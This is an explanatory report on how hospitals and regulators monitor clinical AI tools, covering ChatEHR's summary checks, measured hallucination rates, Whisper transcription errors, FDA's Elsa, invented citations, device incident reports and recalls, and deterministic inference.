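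The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 photographs that nurses submitted in the first six months for poor quality. A dark room widens the pupils and gives a clearer picture, but only two of the 11 clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere, although nurses thought they could read some of those photographs themselves. Each photograph took a minute or more to upload. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened 100 patients instead of 200.

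None of these problems would lower the system's accuracy on stored photographs. To find them, a hospital has to monitor the equipment and the workflow as well as the model's answers.

### ChatEHR's two modes

Stanford Medicine in California has published one of the fullest accounts of such monitoring. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe ChatEHR, which they built to give an LLM a patient's whole record, which may span several years. If the record is too long for the model to process at once, the software splits it and sends the parts separately.

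Staff use ChatEHR through automations and open chat. Stanford has seven automations in routine use, each of which applies a fixed prompt to a defined set of records. One looks for patients who could move to a unit for less serious cases, and another looks for infections after surgery. In open chat, a clinician opens a tab in the record system, chooses which data to include and types any question about the patient. Stanford opened the chat to about 7,000 physicians, nurse practitioners and other senior clinicians in September 2025, and asked them to watch a training video that stressed the need to verify the answers. By July 2026, the system had more than 3,400 active users and had handled over 150,000 sessions, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a web page from the same team.

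The developers of an automation know in advance what question it will answer, so they can build a gold-standard test set. For each patient, they store the relevant part of the record, the prompt, and an answer that clinicians have agreed on. They can then score any model against those answers.

Nobody can write a complete test set for open chat, because users decide what to ask. Shah and colleagues sorted about three months of questions into 849 kinds of task. Only 10 of the 20 most common matched a task in MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks that covers 121 tasks. Even a familiar request may have no single right answer, since a surgeon and a kidney specialist need different summaries of the same patient.

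### What Stanford monitors

Shah and colleagues monitor system integrity, performance and impact.

| | Fixed automations | Open chat |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity: whether the software runs properly | Response times, error codes, repeat extraction of test patients' data | Response times, errors, numbers of users and sessions |
| Performance: whether the output is right | Scores on the test set, clinicians' agreement with individual results | Thumbs up or down, automated checks of summaries |
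| Impact: whether anything changes as a result | Referrals and other actions, time spent reading records | Estimated time savings, running costs |

Stanford periodically extracts some test patients' data again and compares it with the stored copy to catch failures that produce no error message. For example, if a department moves its notes to a new form, ChatEHR might stop receiving them, and the model could still write a fluent answer from the rest of the record.

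Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice automation's suggestions and 77.9% of those from an automation that finds surgical patients who may need a hospital physician's help. These figures cover only flagged patients. According to Shah Lab, the hospice automation screens 600 charts to find between 10 and 40 eligible patients. If staff review only the flagged charts, they will miss any eligible patient the automation didn't flag.

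A hospital could have clinicians read a random sample of the unflagged charts, but small samples would often miss the problem. If 1 in 100 unflagged charts belonged to an eligible patient, each round of screening would miss five or six people, yet a sample of 50 charts would contain none of them about 60% of the time. The gold-standard set can also reveal missed patients, but only those it contains.

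A correct suggestion may also have no effect on a patient's care. Only 20% of the patients whom clinicians confirmed as possible hospice candidates received a referral, and the surgical support service saw half of the patients confirmed as candidates for it. Some patients may have declined hospice care, so the 20% isn't necessarily a failure. But a hospital that monitored only accuracy would not know that most confirmed cases did not lead to a referral or visit.

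### Checking summaries against the record

Requests for summaries make up about 30% of open-chat questions. Stanford has no correct summaries to compare the AI's summaries with, so it checks whether the patient's record supports their contents.

The usual method splits a summary into single claims. The sentence "Mr Lee, who had a stroke in 2019, takes warfarin" contains one claim about the stroke, one about its date and one about the drug. Software looks for evidence on each claim, and a second LLM, called a judge, decides whether the evidence supports it. Stanford's version saves work by checking short passages instead of isolating every claim first:

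1. The software cuts the summary and the record into passages of 500 characters, each overlapping the next by 50.
2. For each passage of the summary, it finds up to 200 passages of the record that are closest in meaning.
3. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decides whether those passages support every clinically relevant fact in the summary passage, and briefly explains its decision.
4. The judge then sorts the unsupported facts. A hallucination has no basis in the record, such as an operation that nobody documented. An inaccuracy contradicts the record, such as a laboratory value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5.

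Shah and colleagues applied this method to 719 summaries from the first three months of general use. They estimate an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary, or 2.33 unsupported claims in all. About half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. A clinician who expects two unsupported claims in every summary will often find fewer and sometimes many more.

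The earlier pilot averaged 2.49 unsupported claims. The later figure is slightly lower, but the users and patients had also changed, so it is weak evidence of improvement. A manual review of summaries from the pilot found that the errors mostly involved the order of events, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, or a mistaken idea of what the doctors were investigating. The average gives all of these errors equal weight.

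The estimate depends on the judge, and Shah and colleagues do not report how often it agreed with clinicians. The judge can flag a true claim if the search fails to find the supporting passage. Two hundred passages contain at most 100,000 characters, while about two-thirds of open-chat queries involved more than 120,000 tokens, several times as much text. In the Scout study described earlier, the records supported 11 of the 17 statements that a different judge had flagged. If the same share of Stanford's flags were wrong, the average would fall from 2.33 to about 0.8. This calculation only illustrates how much a judge's mistakes could matter, because the error rate comes from five patients and another model.

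The judge may also miss errors. Stanford's prompt limits each explanation to one or two sentences, so it may leave out some problems when a passage has several. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that LLM judges themselves need validation and continuing supervision, separately for each quality they assess.

Even a perfect judge of this kind would not detect omissions, because it examines only what the summary contains. A summary could leave out a penicillin allergy and still have no unsupported claims. To check for omissions, someone has to decide what the summary should include. In another Stanford project, clinicians list the key facts for each patient, and several LLMs vote on whether a summary includes them. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* validated this method on 30 inpatients. The method takes more of clinicians' time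 than checking for support, because each new patient needs a new list.

### Error rates in other hospitals

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York posted a preprint in August 2026 on a summary tool built into Epic's record system. Yesil Science's blog post about it, *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), gives the main results. The tool wrote 706 summaries across a seven-hospital system. An automated detector split 671 of them into 40,452 claims and flagged 11.79% as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 claims in an average summary.

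Unlike Stanford's team, the researchers published a test of their detector. It agreed with physicians on all but nine of 295 claims from five other summaries. If all nine were false alarms, and the same rate held throughout, the true share of hallucinations would be about 8.7%. If all nine were errors the detector missed, it would be about 14.8%. Five summaries are too few to narrow this range much.

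Mount Sinai's average of seven flagged claims per summary is not comparable with Stanford's average of 2.33. The Mount Sinai detector judged every claim separately, while Stanford's judge described the problems in each passage. The tools and the lengths of the summaries also differed. A hospital can't use these averages to choose between products unless somebody applies the same method to both.

The Mount Sinai team also had the tool rewrite summaries, and only 37.9% of 385 regenerated pairs had the same meaning. If a single changed claim was enough to make a pair different, individual claims may still have changed rarely. With 60 independent claims per summary, a 98.4% chance of each staying the same would produce that result. Still, two doctors who open the same patient's summary may read different things, and the percentage doesn't measure how much the differences matter.

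Yesil Science also criticises the tool for using an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat one another a good deal, so this figure is a reason to look for omissions but does not show how many there are. Nearly half of the clinicians surveyed (45.9%) were comfortable relying on the output with little verification. That share seems high for a tool that had one in eight of its claims flagged, though Yesil Science treats it as a sign of distrust.

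At UC Davis Health, also in California, physicians assessed an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports that 31 volunteers used it for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the risk it would pose if nobody corrected it. The last column counts scores of 4 and 5.

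| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a serious error of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information included by mistake or credited to the wrong person | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Physicians found a serious error, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes, in 5.3% of the drafts they rated. If that rate held for all 7,545 notes, about 400 drafts would have needed correction to avoid serious risk. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 260 to 620, and the sample wasn't random. The physicians rated their own notes, usually a few hours after the visit, so they knew what the patient had told them, which someone checking a note only against the record would not. But the physicians may also have missed errors that an independent reviewer would have caught.

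Another Stanford team tested AI drafts of the hospital-course summary, the part of a discharge document that explains what happened during the stay. According to Stanford University (2026), the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received optional drafts every morning for ten weeks from August 2025. The medical information service epocrates reports that they used AI text in 57% of 384 discharges and that their main concern was missing details. TechTarget describes the drafts' potential for harm as low. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small unit where physicians knew the patients and could discard a poor draft.

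*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at NYU Langone Health in New York that compared AI and physician drafts of hospital course summaries for 100 general medicine admissions. Some of the researchers worked for Epic, whose record system contains the tool. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that senior physicians rated the AI drafts as more complete than the physicians' drafts but found more inaccuracies in them. Junior doctors nevertheless edited the AI drafts less. NYU Langone has since linked each fact in a summary to the note it came from.

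### What ratings and edits can miss

Users' ratings are easy to collect, but few users give them. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a hospital in Brussels, built a chat assistant into its record system and first tested it with 28 physicians. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, report ratings for only 47 of 815 replies (5.8%). The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over five months 1,028 people used it, but the volume of feedback was lower than in the pilot. Griot and colleagues conclude that routine use makes people less likely to report problems and that hospitals need automated monitoring in addition to user feedback.

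At Stanford, about 5% of chat users give feedback, and two-thirds of it is positive. If complaints fall, the system may have improved, or users may have stopped reporting its errors or stopped noticing them.

Physicians in the Brussels pilot began 142 conversations by asking for a summary. At Stanford's estimated rate, these would have contained about 100 hallucinations, but the pilot produced one report of a hallucination in a summary. Although the hospitals use different models and Stanford's judge makes mistakes, the gap is so large that voluntary reports probably miss most errors.

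The single reported hallucination also shows a weakness of checking against the record. The assistant wrote that doctors were considering palliative care for a patient, which the notes did not mention. The physician who reported it added that it was true, because the team had discussed palliative care but had not yet written it down. An automated judge would have correctly labelled the claim unsupported, even though it was true. Ratings can also mislead, as when one user gave a reply a thumbs up and then commented that it had misreported an eye operation.

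User comments help locate faults outside the model. A doctor in Brussels complained that the assistant seemed unable to read pathology reports, and the team traced the problem to the way the record system indexed them. A judge given only the same incomplete data would not have found the fault.

Some hospitals also monitor how much of each draft clinicians change. In Taylor's data, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A physician who changes almost nothing may have received good drafts or may not be reading them carefully. The results from NYU Langone support the second possibility, since junior doctors there edited drafts less when the drafts were less accurate. Edits are more informative when a hospital also checks the quality of some finished notes.

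### When the model changes

A hospital's LLM can change even if nothing else does, because companies update their models and withdraw old ones. When this happens at Stanford, the team reruns the test set of every automation that uses the model and decides whether to switch to the new version or to a different model. For open chat, the nearest equivalent is checking another sample of summaries after the change.

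The hospital should compare the rerun's results case by case as well as in total, because the score can stay the same while individual answers change, as in the repeated runs described earlier, and the new errors may share a cause. Some answers would change even between two runs of the old model, so the hospital needs a repeat run of that model as a baseline before the provider withdraws it.

A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow if the manufacturer wants to retrain a model several times a year. It can instead ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits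 and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan.

For example, a company might plan to make its eye-screening software work with a second camera, and commit to releasing the update only if the updated software detects at least 90% of the diseased eyes in a new set of 1,000 photographs. As with Stanford's test sets, the company decides how to judge a change before anyone sees the results. However, the FDA's arrangement depends on the manufacturer controlling when its model changes.

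Hospitals often don't have that control. In the Dutch study *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Epic chose and maintained the model behind the hospital's summary tool, and the researchers could not replace it. Kellogg and colleagues warn that a hospital may not even know when a vendor has updated a model, which is a good reason to rerun test sets on a fixed schedule as well as after announced updates.

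Saint-Luc avoids unannounced changes by running an open model on its own computers. Its staff test each new version on MedQA and on the hospital's own tasks. Experienced clinicians then try it in their work for a fixed period, and the hospital releases or rejects it based on their feedback. The server cost $400,000, though the hospital also uses it for other work. Griot and colleagues think a smaller model could run on equipment costing less than $50,000.

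Testing each tool separately becomes harder as the number of tools grows. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping tools that rely on the same ability, such as summarising. In their hypothetical example, three tools each produce a few reports of missing information, too few to reveal a pattern. Combining the reports shows that information is omitted when the input is too long, so one correction can help all three tools. Kellogg and colleagues don't test the idea on hospital data, and they accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

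### What a comparison group would add

Shah and colleagues estimate that open chat could save about $2.2 million of clinicians' time a year, assuming that about 100 people make three queries a day and that each query saves ten minutes. In the randomised trial of Scout, which does similar work, the average saving was 3.7 minutes per task. Using that figure would reduce the estimate to about $0.8 million. The tasks differed, so neither amount is reliable, but the trial at least timed people with and without the tool.

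Clinicians' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. TechTarget reports that physicians in Stanford's pilot of AI-drafted discharge summaries believed they had saved time, but the measured saving was 2.9 minutes and not statistically significant. The drafts were also associated with lower burnout, although burnout scores rose for two of ten physicians. Every physician on the unit received the drafts, so the pilot can't separate their effect from that of a quieter season or of taking part in a study.

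Benefits that a hospital can count can also be hard to attribute to an AI system. Stanford credits its transfer automation with at least $2.4 million a year in extra revenue, from about 1,700 transfers to its lower-acuity unit. Staff could also find suitable patients by reading charts, so some of those transfers would probably have happened anyway. Counts of harm can be misleading too. If an automation detects more infections after surgery, the recorded infection rate may rise even though patients are no worse off.

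An AI tool's error rate should also be compared with that of clinicians, who make mistakes in their own summaries. In the Dutch study, two reviewers assessed an AI summary and a physician's summary for each of 292 cases. Both reviewers trusted the AI summary in 85.3% of cases and the physician's in 95.5%. The AI tool's disadvantage is fairly measured by this gap of about ten percentage points rather than by its distance from 100%. Stanford's estimate of 2.33 unsupported claims has no such comparison, so it can't show whether doctors who read ChatEHR's summaries are better or worse informed than if they had searched the record themselves.

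Hospitals can create a comparison group without giving up routine monitoring. If a hospital can't train everyone at once, it can choose at random which departments start first and compare them with those still waiting. NYU Langone planned to follow its pilot with a similar trial, switching the summary tool on for some clinicians and not for others, then comparing the quality of their notes and the time they spent writing them.

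## Incident reports and what users say

A hospital that monitors an AI system mostly finds the failures it has chosen to look for. Incident reports can describe failures that nobody expected, and interviews and surveys record what users find difficult.

One well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen and may show how, but estimating how often it happens requires knowing how many times people used the system and what share of its failures they reported. Suppose a hospital receives 4 reports of wrong doses in AI-drafted notes one year and 12 the next. The system may have made this error three times as often per note, or staff may have drafted three times as many notes with it. A training session might also have persuaded staff to report errors they used to correct without telling anyone.

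### Speech that nobody spoke

Whisper is a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022, and some companies have built tools on it to transcribe medical visits. Like an LLM, it generates text one token at a time, based on the audio and the text it has already produced. During a long pause, the audio contains almost no sound, but Whisper can still add plausible text to the transcript.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. In 38% of those cases the invented text was harmful, for example because it added violence or a false association. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses, according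 to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), so patients who struggle to speak would probably get more of it.

In a clinic, an invented symptom or drug could pass from the transcript into the patient's record. The doctor who signs the note can check it only from memory, and nobody can check it later if the clinic has deleted the recording. The word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition accuracy, is a poor way to detect such errors, because twenty invented words in a 2,000-word consultation raise it by only one percentage point.

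A later version, Whisper large-v3, still has the problem. In a 2025 test, it produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech, often a filler word or a phrase typical of subtitles. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.9% for the same version on a different set of clips. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports rates of 25% to 36% for four other speech models on recordings of noise. These figures don't show how many medical transcripts are affected, because a consultation is mostly speech.

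Researchers have found ways to reduce these hallucinations. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% fewer hallucinations on audio without speech, and Aparin and colleagues cut the rate they measured from 86.9% to 27.3%. Clinics will benefit only if the companies that make their tools adopt such changes.

### Elsa at the FDA

In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an LLM-based assistant, to speed up work such as reviewing plans for clinical trials. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* that some employees found it accurate and helpful while others said it gave wrong answers. In July, CNN interviewed six current and former employees. According to Gizmodo, three described Elsa as helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies. Employees also said it misrepresented real research.

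Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, had already described a likely cause to RAPS (2025), a society for people who work in regulation. He said Elsa can't hallucinate when it works from a library of documents, because it has to cite them, but without one it "could hallucinate just like any other large language model". Having to cite documents should stop Elsa from inventing a study, but it doesn't stop Elsa from misreading a real one, which was the employees' other complaint.

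The immediate consequence was extra work for employees, who had to check what Elsa told them and could report only the fabrications they noticed. No harm to drug reviews was known, but OECD's *FDA's Elsa AI Tool Fabricates Studies, Raising Drug Approval Safety Concerns* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, describes such harm as a risk if staff trusted the output without oversight.

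Walsh said that about 6,000 people used Elsa each week, so CNN's six interviews can't show how often it invents studies. People with a complaint also have more reason to talk to a journalist. Several news sites and the OECD's register repeated CNN's findings, so counting each account as a separate incident would count the same interviews several times. A report by another newsroom, NOTUS, is better corroboration. EHN's summary of it also mentions broken links and invented citations.

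The FDA (2026) has since released Elsa 4.0, which has secure web search, and has begun connecting it to the agency's data. The FDA says experts verify all of Elsa's output. Its announcement gives no error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the new version invents fewer studies.

### References to papers that do not exist

In early 2026, Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reported the case in *Nature*. The cited title resembled that of a preprint Cabanac had posted in 2021, but the reference listed the wrong journal and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported the error publicly in January, and the journal corrected it in March.

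Brett Duane, one of the dental paper's authors, said that an LLM had suggested the reference, and that it entered the draft by accident and did not affect the conclusions. He also said that the authors had independently verified the references ChatGPT helped them find, so either they didn't check this one or the check failed. Cabanac found the error because the reference listed him as an author. If the LLM had made up the author too, nobody would have received a notification.

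Researchers can go back and count invented references because published references stay public, but they can't do this for most AI failures. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, compared references in 17,842 computational linguistics papers with databases and checked the doubtful ones by hand. For *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues used an automated system to verify 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that they found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. Naddaf and Quill worked with a company that screened about 4,000 publications, then checked the 100 most suspicious themselves and confirmed that 65 contained a reference that did not seem to exist. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) covers 53 papers at NeurIPS with invented references.

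| Study | Papers covered | Share with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | Three computational linguistics conferences | 0.3% in 2024, 2.6% in 2025 |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | About 1.6% in 2025 |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS | At least 1.0% in 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues, from CIDRAP | Open-access biomedical papers | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |

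All four figures are probably too low. Topaz and colleagues left out references without a PubMed identifier, and Practical Neurology notes that they did not measure how many invented references their system missed. Naddaf and Quill checked only 100 publications by hand. The methods differ too much to compare fields, so the rise within the first and last rows is the more reliable finding. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates a much larger total, 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone, but it includes preprints, which no journal has reviewed.

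LLMs are the most likely cause of the rise. Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews and invented nearly 20% of the 176 references. But the audits can't establish where any single false reference came from. Some come from businesses that sell fraudulent papers, and Sakai and colleagues point out that authors may unknowingly copy a false reference from a citation database or reference manager.

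Some of the invented references found by the *Lancet* audit have already appeared in systematic reviews that inform clinical care, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

### A navigation system for sinus surgery

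The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its maker, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. VICE, drawing on a Reuters investigation, says that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 reports, including 10 injuries, between the change and late 2025. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* lists some of the injuries, including a punctured skull base and two strokes that followed damage to an artery.

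The allegation is that the system showed an instrument in the wrong place, the surgeon relied on it, and the patient was injured. The reports don't establish that the system was wrong or that the surgeon relied on it. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* notes that FDA device reports may be incomplete and aren't meant to determine causes. Both stroke patients have sued, but Reuters could not verify their claims. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the system in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

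The rise in reports isn't conclusive either, because surgeons may have used the system more often after the change. An investigator would need the number of operations before and after the change and, for each injury, a record of where the system showed the instrument and where it actually was.

Evidence from another system suggests that surgeons sometimes follow wrong guidance. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which 19 surgeons accepted 61% of incorrect AI suggestions about where to cut (43 of 71) and 77% of correct ones, so they distinguished only weakly between good and bad suggestions.

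Wider counts have the same weakness. Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) gives a total of at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices that use AI. At least 115 of those reports mention a problem with software or an algorithm, according to Ground News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a digest of the Reuters investigation. Many of the other reports may have nothing to do with AI.

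### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

A recall is stronger evidence of a fault than a malfunction report, because it means a device needed correction or removal. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall database. It linked 60 of them (6.3%) to 182 recalls, 109 of which concerned diagnostic or measurement errors.

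Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k), the usual route. For 510(k) clearance, a company must show that its device is similar to one already on sale, but it doesn't have to run a forward-looking study on patients.

Lee and colleagues also checked the FDA's summary of each device for evidence of clinical validation, either on existing data or in a trial. Among recalled devices, 40% of those from private companies had no reported validation, compared with 77.7% from established public companies and 96.9% from smaller public ones. They give no overall share, but their other figures imply that about three-quarters of the recalled devices had no reported validation, and that these devices accounted for about four-fifths of the recalls. After adjustment for factors such as medical specialty, the odds of a recall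 were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% interval, 1.6 to 4.7).

This doesn't prove that validation would have prevented the recalls, since companies that validate their devices may also be more careful in other ways. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, possibly because more hospitals use their products and discover the faults. If so, some devices may have avoided recalls because they have few users rather than because they are sound.

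The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and also found that those lacking information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. The two studies probably cover many of the same devices, so the second is more a check on the first team's methods than a new sample.

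### What users report

FDA employees said a main obstacle to using Elsa, the agency's generative AI, was the time needed to check its output. One told CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable," according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. Journalists chose the interviewees, so their accounts don't show how many users face this obstacle.

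Journal editors face the same work. Alison Johnston, who co-leads a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to flag unusual references and then checks those by hand. Her figure may not be typical, since it comes from one journal among thousands and editors who found fewer fake references would have had less reason to speak to *Nature*.

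Surveys can reach more people, but their answers are easy to misread. In an MIT-led study of medical hallucinations, most of the clinicians who answered a survey said they had encountered them. Suppose a tool makes an error in one answer in 100, and each clinician uses it 500 times a year. About 99% of clinicians would notice at least one error within the year if they caught every error, but only about 39% would if they caught one in ten. The share of users who say they have seen an error therefore depends on how much they use the tool and how closely they check its answers, as well as on its error rate.

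People's accounts of a tool can also be wrong. The Nigerian health workers described earlier probably overrated the LLM's help, and managers can misjudge how their staff use a tool. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) interviewed VA leaders about two AI chat tools that staff may use with patients' data (VA OIG, 2026). The leaders compared the tools to search engines and emphasised the user's responsibility. But the inspectors also examined 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another, and found that 79 were clinical and 56 of those were for drafting notes, according to TechTarget's *OIG found limited coordination, oversight of VA's genAI tools*. Staff probably share their most useful prompts, so these proportions don't describe all use, but they show that staff used the tools for much more than searching.

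### Errors that nobody notices

Incident registers mostly record visible failures, such as a punctured skull. Surgeons in the experiment accepted 43 wrong suggestions. If one of these had come up in a real operation and done no obvious damage, probably no one would have reported it.

A case from drug manufacturing shows how an omission can go unreported. Purolea Cosmetics Lab used AI to write its production procedures, and FDA inspectors found that the company had never carried out process validation, the required proof that a production process works reliably. According to BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, staff told the inspectors that the AI agent had never identified the requirement. Because they didn't know about the omission, they could not have reported it, either on their own or in a survey.

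Surveys and interviews are better than incident reports at capturing errors that users correct. A doctor who deletes a wrong dose before signing a note may see nothing to report, since nobody was harmed, but might describe the error to an interviewer. However, people remember striking cases more readily, so interviews are better for learning what kinds of error occur than for counting them.

### What a useful incident report would contain

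Aviation has long collected reports of near misses as well as accidents. In the United States, pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Hospitals also have systems for reporting harm to patients, but these often have no place to record AI's involvement. VA OIG found no specific way to report safety problems caused by AI-generated notes, according to the summary of its June 2026 report. The VA also could not identify which records staff had written with AI, according to FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds*. If one note contained an invented diagnosis, nobody could search for other AI-written notes to check for similar errors.

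The incidents above suggest what a report should record.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Product, model version, settings and date | Whether the company has since changed the system, or whether Elsa, for example, was working from a document library |
| The input, including any audio or images | Whether the system had the information it needed |
| The exact output and the correct answer | Whether the system was wrong, as with the position of a surgical instrument |
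| What the user did and what happened to the patient | Whether the error caused harm or somebody stopped it in time |
| How and when somebody noticed | Whether routine checks would catch the next one |
| The results of several reruns | Whether the error recurs every time or only occasionally |
| The number of uses in the same period | The lowest error rate consistent with the reports |

The hospital or the manufacturer has to supply the last item, because the person making the report can't know it. The VA can't supply it for its chat tools. Thousands of its staff use them, but TechTarget reports that the inspectors found no way to measure how widely staff use them for clinical care.

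## Tests of measures that make systems more dependable

Developers can do much to reduce the failures described so far, but each remedy works on only some of them. For example, a method that removes random errors may not fix errors that a system makes every time, and a method that catches false statements may miss omissions. The most useful evidence comes from comparing the same system with and without the remedy.

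### Software that gives the same answer every time

Even at temperature zero, other traffic on a server can change a model's answer, because it changes the order in which numbers are added. Deterministic inference means running the model so that this can't happen, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains one way to do it. Standard software splits a long sum according to how much of the processor is free, so it might add 1,000 numbers in four pieces of 250 one time and in a single piece the next. The lab's version always uses pieces of 256, with a shorter one at the end, however many other requests are waiting.

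To test this, the lab gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. With standard software, the model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. With the new software, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

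The main drawback is lower speed. In another of the lab's tests, a batch of requests took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode slows SGLang, a widely used open program for running LLMs, by 34% on average, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Other users' requests can also slow down. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable answer forced every request in its batch onto the slower software, and the server's output fell by 56%.

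Newer designs are meant to avoid this. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) describe systems that keep the standard software but control the batch size, filling empty slots with padding. BlockLock always processes 256 slots when it generates text, so a server with few requests does a lot of work on empty slots. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) claims a negligible slowdown for one important step, but this is the developer's account of its own software.

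A deterministic setting may not make results fully repeatable. *Vosti* (2026) varied the batch size, how the server divided long prompts, and how it reused earlier computations, and found numerical mismatches in the deterministic modes of both SGLang and vLLM, another popular program. These mismatches don't always change the text, but a hospital that needs identical answers should test for them under its own traffic. Changing the graphics card or software version can also alter the results.

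Determinism makes errors repeatable without making them rarer. Suppose a developer fixed in advance the random choices of system B, which has a 90% chance of being right on any letter. B would still misroute about 10% of letters, but like system A it would misroute the same ones each time, so a rerun would no longer expose the errors. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw something similar when they lowered the temperature of their two clinical agents. The agents' orders became much more consistent, but the share of runs that passed rose only from 30% to 31% for Qwen and from 18% to 22% for Llama.

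However, repeatable errors are easier to investigate. A hospital can reproduce an incident exactly, and a scientist can publish an analysis that others can rerun. Repeatability does not protect either of them against the effects of rewording, because a note with one word changed is a new input and may produce a different output.

### Voting and second models

Voting over several runs removes errors that vary between runs and keeps those that recur. The repeated runs of CliniCARE-Bench, described earlier, can be used to estimate how much voting could help on realistic medical cases. Claude Opus 4.8 was right in 72.7% of runs. It was right all three times on 64.2% of cases and gave the same wrong verdict all three times on 15.5%. To account for its other right answers, it must have been right exactly twice on between about 5% and 13% of all cases. A majority vote would therefore have scored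 between about 69% and 77%. If every case had been equally hard and every run independent, the vote would have scored about 82%. For the five systems tested, the largest possible gain from voting was between four and six percentage points, and it would have required three runs per case instead of one.

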